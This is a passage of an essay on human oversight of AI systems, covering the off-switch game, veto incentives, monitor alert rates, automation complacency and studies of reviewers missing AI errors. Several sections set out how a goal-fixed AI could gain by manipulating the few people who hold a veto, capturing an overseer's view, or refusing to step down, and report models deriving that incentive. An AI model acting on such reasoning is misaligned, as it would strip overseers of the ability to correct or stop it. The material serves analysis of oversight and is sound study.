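
If the assistant always asks, her best policy is to say yes only when she has version 2.0, which yields (−1 + 5)/4 = 1 on average. If it instead runs the older code without asking and consults her only about the newer code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. So even an assistant that completely shares her goals will sometimes act without asking her.

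An official can gain when a system acts without asking her, but she can't tell from that alone whether it was being helpful or had a bad aim. Garber and colleagues show that the system can always defer if she knows everything it knows, but that giving her somewhat more information may make it defer less. The off-switch result therefore supports oversight most reliably where she knows as much as the system, but an expert system is useful largely because it knows things she doesn't.

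### The price of a veto

In *The Veto Variable*, Clark asks what happens when a system lacks the kind of uncertainty the game requires. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and Clark revised it with the help of panels of language models. Clark divides the human veto into *capacity*, whether the switch exists and works, and *propensity*, how likely people are to use it.

Suppose a system treats its goal as settled and expects intervention to teach it nothing and correct none of its mistakes. If intervention has probability *v* and causes an average loss of *L*, the veto reduces the system's expected value by *vL*. For example, if success is worth 100, the chance of intervention is 0.1 and the average loss is 50, the reduction is 5. The calculation is the same whatever the goal is, so any such system would gain from making intervention less likely, provided that doing so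 used up less value than it saved.

The system could put up with oversight, make itself indispensable, influence its overseers or remove them. A system whose goal really is human welfare has no reason to kill everybody, but it may still have a reason to manipulate the few people who hold the veto. Clark puts their number very roughly at 20,000, out of 8.1 billion. If the system's goal is the sum of everyone's welfare, and manipulation harms only the people manipulated, the total hardly changes. This calculation rests on several such assumptions, and Clark allows that manipulation may often not be worthwhile.

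Clark gave eight current models the premises without the paper's vocabulary to see whether they could reach the basic argument by themselves. Six derived the full incentive in most of their attempts. A single AI model scored the answers. The experiment shows only that models can produce the reasoning, not that any of them acts on it.

Designers can take a goal from this apparent case against oversight. If interventions set the system back by 5 but also catch mistakes that would have set it back by 8, it is better off by 3 with an overseer than without one. Clark accepts that the argument fails for a system that expects correction to be worth having, and describes the task of alignment as keeping the veto "cheap to pay and expensive to evade". People have little reason to interrupt a system that rarely goes wrong, so such a system loses little from the veto. Whether training produces systems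 of this kind is an open question, and Clark guesses that it usually doesn't.

Clark also draws a distinction that virtual control needs, between *trust* and *capture*. With trust, an overseer becomes less inclined to step in because she has seen the system's work accurately and approves of it. With capture, she becomes less inclined because the system has distorted what she sees. The log looks the same in both cases, since she doesn't intervene. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt imagined someone who stands ready to interfere with a person's choice but never needs to, and argued that the person is still responsible for the choice. Clark argues that an overseer who holds such a power without using it is in control only if her inaction is her own doing rather than the system's. An editor who leaves an article alone because she likes it is still in control, but not if the author has arranged for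 her to see only the good pages.

### Letting machines do the watching

Defenders of oversight admit that people are often bad at monitoring. Sterz and colleagues call the research findings mixed, and they repeat the critics' point that designers build a system to outperform human experts and then ask those same experts to catch its errors. When a system is reliable, it can even be rational for people to pay attention to something else, and they eventually become careless out of habit.

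One answer is to have a second AI system read every decision and pass the doubtful ones to an official, who alone can reverse them or halt the process. Sterz and colleagues describe simpler tools of this sort. In hiring, software could set aside the applicants whom the system has clearly treated fairly, leaving a person far fewer cases to review. In another method, the machine proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability. If the set has only one answer, the machine uses it, and if it has several, a person chooses among them. For some tasks, having people choose from such a set made the combined decisions more accurate.

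A monitor that selects which decisions an official reviews could make her much more effective, even if it is far from perfect. Suppose ten of the day's 10,000 benefit decisions are wrong, and an official has time to read a hundred and recognises nine in ten of the errors she reads. If she picks the hundred at random, she will find about one error every eleven days. If a monitor gets eight of the ten errors into her hundred, she will find about seven a day. How well human and AI monitors do in practice has to be measured.

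She still has virtual control if the monitor applies her standard and she can judge what it sends her, much like an editor who relies on an assistant to mark doubtful passages. But she never sees the two errors the monitor misses, and if it has the same blind spots as the benefit system, they will be the same kind of error every day. Spot checks would reveal this slowly, because even if she also read twenty unmarked decisions a day, she would find a missed error only about once every eight months. The city would learn much sooner what the monitor overlooks by planting errors of known kinds.

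The official also has to understand the cases she receives. Clark concedes that trust requires an overseer who can evaluate the system's conduct, and that such evaluation gets harder as systems become more capable. If the official approves whatever the monitor recommends because she can no longer tell whether it is right, she has formal authority over the decision but isn't exercising her own judgment.

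## The case that they cannot, or that it would not be enough

Critics of human oversight expect many overseers to lose the ability to judge what they approve, as machines come to understand things that people don't. Some add that a weak overseer can be worse than none, because having one persuades people to accept a system they should have refused. Others would object even if oversight worked, because people who only stand ready to intervene may have lost something that holding a veto can't restore.

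### When the overseer understands less than the machine

Few voters or elected politicians could set an interest rate, but between them they have some control over the central bank. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that this works because the people who govern and the people they govern have always had roughly similar minds. Rost calls this *cognitive comparability* and thinks political theorists rely on it without stating it. To see what happens without it, Rost imagines an AI system, far more capable than any person or institution, that holds a limited public office, such as checking whether countries keep to a treaty. The system honestly tries to do its job, so the problems don't come from bad intentions.

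A central bank publishes minutes, its governors answer questions in the legislature, and politicians choose the next governors. These checks can fail separately. If the minutes are vague, legislators can ask harder questions, and if the answers are evasive, they can appoint somebody else. But the checks all depend on someone being able to tell whether the bank is doing well, which legislators can do with help from their staff economists. If nobody could follow the reasoning of Rost's AI system, legislators would learn little from its minutes, couldn't evaluate its answers, and wouldn't know when to remove it.

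Suppose each of the legislature's three checks catches half of the bank's serious mistakes. If the checks work independently, one serious mistake in eight escapes all three. If they all depend on the same understanding, so that they succeed and fail together, half escape, the same as with a single check.

Rost finds the same dependence elsewhere. National experts, the European Parliament and the courts can each check the European Commission, the EU's unelected executive, because they can understand what it proposes, though critics think it still isn't challenged enough. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, as long as it didn't determine the sentence. Rost thinks judges can keep to that limit because they can form their own view of a defendant. COMPAS is a simple statistical model, and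 researchers found that it predicted no better than untrained volunteers who had very little information. Judges couldn't see how it worked, but only because its developer claimed a trade secret. Rost calls this *opacity*, which disclosure or better tools could fix, and distinguishes it from *incomprehensibility*, where people couldn't follow the reasoning even if they saw all of it.

Part of the argument is true by definition. Rost calls a gap in ability "radical" once overseers can no longer evaluate the agent well enough for the usual checks to work, so those checks fail whenever the gap is radical. How large a gap has to be before this happens is still an open question, and so is whether overseers need to follow a machine's reasoning or only judge its results.

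People often control experts whose work they don't understand. A shopkeeper who knows nothing about accountancy can see whether the tax office fines her, ask a second accountant to look over the books, and hire somebody else if she is unhappy. Each of these methods has a counterpart for AI.

Judging by outcomes works well when they are easy to measure, arrive soon and are hard for the expert to misrepresent. Inflation meets these conditions fairly well. A wrongly refused benefit claim meets them less well, because the family may lose its home eight months later and nobody can be sure the refusal was the cause. Rost adds that a very capable agent may change the world so much that overseers can't tell what would have happened without it, and that it may foresee how they will measure its performance and shape the measurements. The overseers could look for better measures, but the agent might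 understand better than they do whether a measure captures what they care about. The shopkeeper has a small version of this problem if her accountant avoids a fine this year with a scheme that will ruin her in six years.

A rival's advice can make up for some of what the overseer doesn't know. Legislators know less economics than central bankers, but some of the legislators' staff know as much, so it may be enough that someone on the overseer's side can follow the argument. Suppose the city has a second firm's system decide the same 10,000 claims, and each system gets 100 wrong. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong about the same claim roughly once a day, and they will disagree about 198 others, which an official can look into. If half of each system's errors are shared, they will disagree about only 100 claims, and 50 wrong decisions will pass unnoticed. With fewer disagreements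 to look into, the official may conclude that things are going well. She also has to decide which system is right when they disagree. Rost studies a single agent but allows that several, with different goals, could check one another, and even suggests that any workable proposal would need them.

Dismissal requires the least understanding, since the shopkeeper can sack her accountant on a hunch. A city can likewise cancel a software contract, so Rost's claim that replacing staff has no equivalent when the agent isn't a person seems too strong. But the city then needs someone else to do the work. If it closed its claims office years ago, dismissing the system would leave 10,000 people a day without an answer.

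A powerful agent must also be unable to refuse to step down. In emergencies, the Romans gave one man, the dictator, full authority for up to six months. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, resigned after sixteen days, as soon as he had dealt with the crisis. Rost argues that the arrangement worked because the dictator had only a limited advantage over everyone else, and because he had a lot to lose among the people he lived with if he stayed on. A machine with a much larger advantage might have no such reason to leave.

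So people can oversee a system that is better than they are at a task, just as an editor can check an article she couldn't have written, as long as she can read it. Rost's argument is much stronger when a system surpasses people at nearly everything, including choosing how to measure its work. To oversee such a system, people would have to rely mainly on rival machines, and they would need some reason to trust those machines.

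### Oversight that makes things worse

In the off-switch calculation, an inattentive overseer seemed harmless only in comparison with running the same system without an overseer. A city deciding whether to buy the system has to compare it with what the city does now.

Suppose a city's caseworkers wrongly decide 100 of 10,000 benefit claims each day, and a proposed system would get 500 wrong. Nobody would buy the system to run unsupervised, but the vendor points out that an official will watch it. Everyone assumes that she will correct nine errors in ten, leaving only 50, so the city buys it. In practice she corrects 41 per cent, as the inattentive overseer did earlier, and 295 errors stand. Claimants now receive almost three times as many wrong decisions as before, even though she corrects 205 a day.

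In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) argues that something like this happens with real policies. Green collected 41 documents from around the world, including laws, bills and official guidance, and found three approaches. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, some require that officials be free to depart from its advice, and others require "meaningful" human oversight. An agency can satisfy the restriction by employing someone to sign everything. A right to human review after the decision helps only people who know about it and are able to wait. None of the policies that require meaningful oversight defines it.

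Green draws on research into how people work with automated advice, which a later section examines, and concludes that officials can't reliably do what any of these policies ask. As a result, the policies reassure legislators and the public about systems that nobody is really correcting.

Green's main example is the *Loomis* case. The Wisconsin court worried that COMPAS might be inaccurate or biased and that using it might violate due process, so it required a list of warnings with each score and relied on the judge's discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this contradictory, because the score is supposed to improve sentences and can't do that without changing some of them. If the judges weren't comfortable with the program, Green says, they should have kept it out of sentencing.

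Green also argues that human oversight shifts blame from the people who sell and adopt a system to the people who operate it. Detroit police arrested a man solely because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The three companies behind the technology blamed the officers who had used it. So did the police chief, who said that the investigation had failed, not the facial recognition, though he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The detective and the commanding officer faced discipline. Green thinks the chief and the vendors were more responsible than the detective because they had chosen to put the system into use.

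Madeleine Clare Elish, whose work Green cites on this pattern, calls a person in the detective's position a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. Similarly, the nearest person absorbs the blame for a technical failure, which protects the institution and its technology. The term fits an official on the loop particularly well, because she may have had no part in a decision, but on paper she could have stopped it. If she lacks the time or information to use this reserve power, she is held responsible for decisions she could not control.

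One reply is that these objections apply only to badly designed oversight. Green partly agrees, and says that how much oversight can be improved is an open empirical question. For example, asking people for a provisional decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion can help. Green also uses "human oversight" narrowly, to mean a person's judgment when an algorithm produces a particular result, so the argument doesn't rule out institutions that watch a whole system and can withdraw it. Green recommends something similar. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it in writing, with evidence that any proposed human oversight works, and then obtain public approval. If the city had tested its official with planted errors before signing, it would have learned that she caught fewer than half of them, and it could have kept its caseworkers.

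The reply therefore addresses most of the problem of false reassurance, provided that agencies run such tests and act on the results. It does less to stop leaders from shifting blame. Green expects even reliable oversight to make them less accountable for choosing a system, since they could still point to the person whose job was to check it.

Virtual control fails altogether when people object to what a system is for. If residents think the police shouldn't scan faces in the street at all, an overseer who removes every mistaken match makes the scanning more accurate and harder to oppose. Because her job is to check for mistakes, someone else has to be able to question whether the city should have the system.

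### A master who means well

Some critics would object even to a machine that made no mistakes and wished people well. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky remarked that, if we were lucky, intelligent machines might decide to keep us as pets. In 2023 the philosopher Robert Sparrow used Pettit's theory to argue that this would be a bad outcome however kind the owners were. *Freedom, AI and God* (Luck, 2024) sets out Sparrow's argument before answering it.

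Sparrow starts from the claim that people should want to be free, and so should not want anything to dominate them. He argues that a superintelligent AI could interfere in their choices at will, so even a friendly one would be a benevolent dictator. Asking people what they wanted and explaining everything it did would not be enough, in his view, because the final check on a government is its citizens' ability to overthrow it. He doubts that anyone could overthrow a superintelligence. People also couldn't meet it as equals, and would fail what Pettit calls the *eyeball test*, which people pass if they can look one another in the eye without bowing and scraping. Sparrow concludes that we shouldn't want even a friendly superintelligence to exist.

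Sparks and Jayaram's point that algorithms have no will of their own is easier to believe of a loan-scoring program than of a machine that understands people and makes plans about them. The philosopher Niko Kolodny has raised a more basic challenge, which Pettit acknowledges, to the role that republicans give non-domination in deciding what the law and the state should do.

Luck accepts that a friendly superintelligence would dominate people but denies that this would have to be bad. Luck argues that an all-powerful and perfectly good God could also interfere in anyone's life, and that nobody could remove God or face God as an equal. If Sparrow is right, people should hope that God doesn't exist. Luck finds no difference between God and the superintelligence that would make only the superintelligence's domination bad. Anyone who would welcome God's existence therefore has to reject one of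 Sparrow's premises, and Luck rejects the premise that people should want to be completely free.

Luck then imagines a future in which a friendly AI helps people transform themselves. These people become decadent, fear losing their luxuries, and decide to attack every alien civilisation that might one day threaten them. A machine that couldn't act against human interests would have to allow the attack, whereas one that could do so would stop it. Luck thinks the second machine is plainly better, even though it dominates people. On this view, people should want *optimal* freedom, which means as much freedom as possible while leaving room for a dominator that interferes only when that is right.

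Luck finds support in philosopher Anca Gheaus's work on parents. She argues that parents should be able to dominate their children, because taking away that power would also destroy the intimacy and care children need. But she also argues that parents should dominate their children as little as they can.

The comparison with God will persuade only people who would welcome God, and a republican could accept that people shouldn't. It also leaves out that people decide what to build but don't decide whether God exists. The comparison with parents may help Sparrow more than Luck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that critics think Pettit's theory makes loving care look suspicious, and that one answer is to count a parent's power as less dominating when abuse carries a legal penalty. Courts have power over parents, but nothing has power over Sparrow's superintelligence. If people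 can't follow its reasoning, they also can't tell whether it is interfering for the right reasons. Even Luck isn't confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of dominator.

A real reserve power would answer Sparrow's argument. If people could overrule the machine or switch it off, its power would be under their control, like that of the friend with the key to the alcohol cabinet. Hamilton uses Pettit's word *antipower* for this reciprocal power over those who govern one's life. It would have to work in practice, since Rost points out that a formal right to override does little for people who can't exercise it. Sparrow's argument therefore applies only when virtual control fails. But this answer gives up what Luck wanted, because people who could overrule the machine could also stop it from saving the aliens.

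### The last word and nothing to do

In 2008 the political theorist Patchen Markell argued that freedom from domination, which concerns who controls events, isn't enough. People can also suffer what he calls *usurpation*, the loss of their involvement in what happens.

Suppose an AI system decides a city's benefit claims, plans its bus routes and allocates its school places. Residents can look up any decision, and they can vote as equals to reverse it or turn the system off. The system's decisions are so good that nobody has called a vote for twenty years. In a neighbouring city, residents sit on committees that argue about the same matters, take longer and make more mistakes. Nobody in either city lives at another's mercy. On Markell's view, residents of the first city could still complain that their city is run without their involvement.

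The veto doesn't much help the people who hold it, because it can only stop or reverse something, and the better virtual control works, the less often they need to use it.

A defender of virtual control can say that standing ready involves more than having the power to intervene. The editor reads every article and decides what kind of magazine she wants. Residents who watch their benefit system and regularly argue about whom it should help are involved in it, even if they never reverse a decision. This reply is fair as far as it goes, but a city that needs only seven officials to handle its doubtful claims leaves most residents with nothing to watch.

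If people gave the work away, what has been usurped? Hardly anyone wants to sit on a drainage committee. But Rost describes how such choices can add up. A legislature sees a capable system do well in one area and sensibly gives it another, then a third. Every step is democratic, and at the end the legislature has little left to do. Other writers call this kind of slow loss of human influence *gradual disempowerment*. Residents born after the last transfer also won't have agreed to any of it.

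Rost also draws on the philosopher Andreas Follesdal, who holds that communities have a reason to govern themselves even when a higher authority would do it more efficiently, because self-government is valuable in itself. If so, some inefficiency is worth accepting, though how much depends on the decision. A claimant waiting for rent money gains nothing from having her neighbours debate her case, but they may gain a good deal from deciding together who should qualify for help. A city could take Markell's complaint seriously by leaving individual claims to the system, under supervision, and keeping the rules under its residents' active control. A reserve power over the rules would be enough to answer Sparrow, but it wouldn't give residents a part in making the rules.

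### If the machine could be wronged

If an AI system were a subject with interests of its own, an official who could switch it off at will would dominate it, as a kindly master dominates a slave. Luck and Rost write about the domination of people, and the wider theory offers only a starting point for thinking about the domination of AI systems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as agreed that only agents can be dominated, meaning things able to act intentionally on beliefs and desires. Being an agent can't be enough for a complaint, though. Pettit's furniture-straightening robot is an agent, but few people would think unplugging it wronged it.

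If a system did have interests, the dispute about caregivers would apply to its overseers. On Pettit's account, even loving parents dominate their children when nothing outside the family restrains them. Critics such as the philosopher Marilyn Friedman think that people dominate others only when they use power arbitrarily, or try to. By Friedman's standard, an overseer who intervened only for good reasons would do no wrong, but Pettit's would still require a check on the overseer's power, perhaps a duty to give reasons and a penalty for shutting the system down without any. Such a check would make the overseer slower to intervene, even when people's safety depended on it. Luck's argument might then justify weakening the check, because if it can be right for a machine to dominate people, it can also be right for people to dominate a machine, at least while they can't tell whether it is safe.

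## Whether an overseer who seldom acts will notice what goes wrong

Virtual control starts with watching for errors, which is harder when the system makes few of them. If the housing benefit system got one decision in five wrong, the official supervising it would find errors every morning and soon learn to recognise them. If it gets only one in a thousand wrong, she may go a week or more without seeing an error, so she gets little practice at recognising them and has little reason to expect one in the next letter.

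For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed twelve regular users of AI about times when they had accepted its work too easily. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Some had decided to check less because little was at stake, which may have been sensible. Others realised only afterwards that they had checked less, for example when an AI cited an article that didn't exist.

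Psychologists studied this problem long before there were AI systems to supervise. In 1948 Norman Mackworth published experiments in which people watched a pointer tick round a blank dial for two hours and reported its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more jumps after the first half hour. Lisanne Bainbridge later called it an irony of automation that giving routine work to a machine turns people into supervisors while depriving them of the experience they need to step in. In 2010 Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research on *automation complacency*, the tendency to check a usually reliable automatic system too little. They found it in experts as well as beginners, mainly when other tasks competed for attention, and simple practice didn't overcome it.

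### The operator in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's self-driving system killed a pedestrian crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator was on the loop, sitting behind the wheel to take over if the system failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reports that she had been operating the car for about 19 minutes, and concludes that she failed to monitor the road because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at 39 miles an hour.

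ISHN's *NTSB report on deadly automated vehicle crash slams Uber for safety lack* reports that the system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact. At the speed it was travelling, the car would cover nearly 100 metres in that time. Bus & Motorcoach News' *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle* quotes the NTSB's finding that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the pedestrian or make the impact less severe. The operator in the car had a steering wheel, a brake and every reason to use them, but she did not know that somebody was in the road.

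The board also blamed Uber for supervising its operators badly and for having no adequate way to deal with their complacency. An employer who pays someone to watch a machine has to expect their attention to drift, and check whether it has. One crash can't show how often operators stop paying attention, because an uneventful trip produces no accident report even if the operator was looking at her phone.

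### Errors that look like success

After their interviews, Dissanayake and colleagues gave 36 people six programming tasks each and an AI agent to write the code. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, and in two it visibly failed an automatic check. In the other two it passed the check but broke one of the requirements, and only someone who read the code closely or tried unusual inputs would notice the defect. The researchers had told all participants that the checks covered only the basics. Participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects, or 39 per cent.

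On 34 of the 43 tasks where participants missed a defect, they rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, though some of the extra time must have gone on the repair. The benefit office will learn more about how carefully its official is checking from the time she spends on a file than from asking her how sure she is.

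A visible failure made participants more alert, but not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after one, but only one of 11 when a single correct task came in between. Six people contributed to the second figure, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but it suggests that a visible failure may do little to help people catch a defect two tasks later.

Experts reviewing work in their own field also miss many errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos caught 44 per cent of planted errors and wrongly rejected 10 per cent of the correct ratings. They caught 29 per cent of errors that were off by two points and 55 per cent of those off by four. They also tended to leave their own ratings unchanged even when they disagreed with the AI's, so recognising an error didn't always lead to a correction.

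*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) followed a person working with a team of agents on three real experiments. The person detected 12, 12 and 26 per cent of the errors made by one group of agents. These low rates are less alarming because other agents were also checking, and often traced problems through code and log files while the person judged whether the results made physical sense. The person also made mistakes. They once said that no data had arrived, and the lead agent pointed to the files.

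Asking people to approve each action doesn't solve the problem. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action. Another wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for actions such as spending money and deleting files. A third relied on an automatic reviewer.

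The 35 people with standing rules did worst. They faced 245 unrequested actions and let 148 through, blocking about 40 per cent. From the differences Yan reports, the automatic reviewer blocked about 54 per cent and the people who had to approve every action blocked about 60 per cent. The standing rules were rarely too lax. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and they approved 133 of the 148 actions that went through. Some may have seen that an action was unrequested and not minded, so the figures don't measure noticing alone.

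All these rates could mislead in either direction. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticizes controlled studies in this field for mostly using artificial tasks and indirect measures, and people may take less care when nothing real depends on the answer. But errors were also far more common in these experiments than in any system a city would want to run. A third of the programming tasks contained a hidden defect, and more than a third of Yan's actions were unrequested. Errors are rare in real oversight, and people miss a larger share of errors when they are rare.

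### Missing what is rare

In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) analysed experiments in which students sorted images of blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When one image in ten showed a cancerous cell, students missed 51.1 per cent of the cancerous cells, and they missed a smaller share when cancerous cells were more common. The researchers had told them the proportion in advance, so they weren't misjudging how rare the cells were. People who expect the answer "healthy" give it more often. The same thing happens to radiologists and airport baggage screeners.

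A second opinion doesn't help much if the second person has the same expectation. In these experiments a majority vote usually beat an individual, but when only one image in ten was cancerous it missed even more of the cancerous cells. The reason is arithmetical. If each person has a 48.9 per cent chance of recognising a cancerous cell and they judge independently, the chance that at least two out of three recognise it is

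0.489³ + 3 × 0.489² × 0.511 ≈ 0.484.

Adding voters makes the group worse whenever the typical member is more likely to be wrong than right.

Epping and colleagues then ran a field experiment on a platform where people label medical images. A fifth of the unlabelled images showed cancerous cells. The platform mixed in test images with known answers and told workers afterwards whether they had labelled them correctly. Workers missed fewer cancerous cells in the unlabelled images when half of the test images were cancerous than when a fifth were. So planting errors can keep an overseer alert as well as measure how alert she is.

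Feedback may also explain an improvement in Dissanayake's study, where participants fixed 28 per cent of hidden defects in the first round and 51 per cent in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had done. Practice could account for some of that gain.

Planting errors takes a lot of work when real ones are very rare. If one benefit decision in a thousand is wrong, the city would have to plant about 25 errors for every hundred real decisions so that one in five of the decisions the official reads is wrong. She would then spend a fifth of her time on fakes. Planting takes much less work when something has already narrowed down what she reads.

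### Knowing the job and reading the explanation

Knowledge of the work helps people notice errors more than familiarity with AI does. In Dissanayake's study, advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent of the hidden defects and beginners 17 per cent, but people who often used AI agents did no better than people who didn't. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and then 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 80 to 20 per cent. Very experienced readers' accuracy fell less, from 82 to 46 per cent.

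Teaching people about AI doesn't seem to be enough either. NEJM Clinician describes a trial with 44 physicians who had each completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who could consult a chatbot with planted errors reasoned significantly worse about the cases than those whose chatbot had none. Since everyone had taken the course, the trial can't show whether it helped, only that doctors who took it were still vulnerable to the errors.

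Doctors did better at noticing errors in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, a randomised trial in which general cardiologists used a language model's assessments of patients. They reported clinically significant fabrications in 6.5 per cent of the model's responses. They usually identified these, and doctors working with the model made fewer errors overall. However, they were checking work in their own field, one patient at a time, and many of the fabrications were mild. The 6.5 per cent also includes only what cardiologists reported, so it excludes any fabrications that none of them recognised.

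Having the system explain itself is an obvious remedy, but it barely improved overseers' accuracy in one small study. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, redesigned the record that a web-browsing agent gives of its steps. The new display listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, marked which requirements the agent had met, and linked each one to the evidence. Twelve people used both the old and new displays to judge whether the agent's answers were correct. With the new one, they recognised wrong answers in 230 seconds on average, down from 271, and their accuracy went from 73 to 77 per cent. They were also more confident in the wrong answers they accepted, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6 for the old display.

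The study is small, but its design suggests a reason. The marks followed the agent's reasoning, so if that reasoning wrongly counted a requirement as met, the display showed a green tick. In an earlier round, people who accepted wrong answers had often defended them by saying that the agent's approach was reasonable. An explanation from the system can't give the overseer an independent view of it, and a tidy explanation may make her less inclined to look for such a view. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, also reports that explanations don't reliably reduce misplaced trust and sometimes increase it.

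### The call workers who overrode the score

The most encouraging evidence comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, whose workers decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a statistical tool that scored each case's risk from 1 to 20. It labelled the most serious cases "mandatory", meaning a worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. The county later discovered that the tool had been miscalculating some of its inputs and had therefore shown some wrong scores.

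*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores that workers saw with the ones they should have seen. Workers investigated 66 per cent of all cases labelled mandatory, but only 57 per cent of those that had the label by mistake. They were better at spotting scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher and about 30 per cent of the rest. Workers were about as likely to investigate a family that belonged in the mandatory group whatever score the tool displayed, even one more than 12 points too low.

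The workers' overrides also seem to have been good. When workers investigated cases in that middle band, the county later offered services in more than half of those with a score that was too low, compared with 15 per cent of the others.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for this. Workers had heard the call themselves and could look up the family's records, so they had other information to go on when a score was wrong. They had also made these decisions for years without the tool. And because the tool gave a number with no explanation, they weren't tempted to skip the records. The study couldn't vary any of these conditions, so these explanations remain informed guesses, but they fit what happened in the experiments.

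But the hotline workers decided every case themselves, with the score as advice, so they weren't on standby. The study shows that people can catch a machine's mistakes in a job they are doing. It gives less reason to expect this of people who have stopped doing the job, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether workers hired after the tool arrived would do as well.

The workers also repeatedly compensated for the fault, apparently without realising that there was one. Each of them saw a score that didn't fit a family, but somebody would have had to compare many such cases to see that the tool was miscalculating.

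### One alert in twenty-two

If people can't find rare errors by reading everything, a monitor has to select what they read. Suppose a city's AI agents take 100,000 actions and one in a thousand is harmful. An automatic monitor catches 95 per cent of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the harmless ones. It flags 95 of the 100 harmful actions and 1,998 of the 99,900 harmless ones, so only about one in 22 of its 2,093 alerts is for a harmful action. At five minutes each, the alerts take about 174 hours to review, which is more than four weeks' work for one person.

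| Harmful actions | Harmless actions wrongly flagged | Alerts per 100,000 actions | Share of alerts that are real | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 2,093 | 4.5% | 174 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.5% | about 595 | 16% | 50 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | about 195 | 49% | 16 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2% | about 2,009 | 0.5% | 167 |

In the last row, the agents are ten times safer and the monitor is unchanged. The reviewer still has almost as much to read, because nearly all of it is false alarms, and those don't decrease when the agents become safer. But she now finds a real problem about once every eighteen hours, instead of about once every two.

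Her own mistakes add to the monitor's. Only 4.5 per cent of her alerts are real cases, a smaller share than cancerous cells made up of the students' images. If she missed 51.1 per cent of the real cases, as the students did, she would stop about 46 of the 100 harmful actions, although the monitor had found 95. An experienced reviewer should do better than a student looking at blood cells, but the earlier estimate that a benefit official would find about seven errors a day with a monitor's help assumed that she recognised nine in ten of the errors she read. If she recognised half, she would find four.

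A reviewer can therefore stop more harmful actions with a monitor that flags fewer of them. Suppose a more selective monitor flags only 80 of the 100 harmful actions but wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones. The reviewer gets about 180 alerts, nearly half of them real. If she then recognises nine in ten of the real ones, she stops 72 harmful actions in 15 hours, compared with 46 in 174 hours before. How much better she would become at recognising them would have to be measured, and the 20 harmful actions that the monitor misses would still need some other check.

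### More work than anyone reads

Programmers are the first large profession to face this workload. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that in many organisations, AI-written code is arriving faster than people can review it. Some want to give up on human review, and one company, StrongDM, has instructed its agents that people must not review the code. Others insist that a person approve every change. At Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, human code review has become the bottleneck, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*.

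*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed a company that told its developers to double their output with AI. By April 2026 each developer was producing about 1.8 times as many code changes as before. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share with an automatic review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. If these figures cover the same period, then for every 100 changes developers used to make, they were now making about 180, and the number that people reviewed rose from 89 to about 122, while the number that no person reviewed rose about fivefold, from 11 to about 58.

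This doesn't seem to have damaged the code much. The number of changes that developers later undid rose 1.4 times, less than the total number of changes did. Human reviewers also left slightly more comments on AI-written changes than on others. But developers only undo a change after somebody notices it was bad, so the count doesn't include faults that nobody has found yet.

People who have to approve an agent's actions one at a time often stop reading the requests or turn on automatic approval. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) collected 290 reports of agents damaging people's files. User review played a part in 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request showed a command but not its effect on the files. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), on how software practitioners handle these requests,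 warns that a run of approvals may reflect tiredness and deadlines and shouldn't be mistaken for growing trust. An agent therefore shouldn't treat past approvals as permission to ask less often.

### Nine days in July

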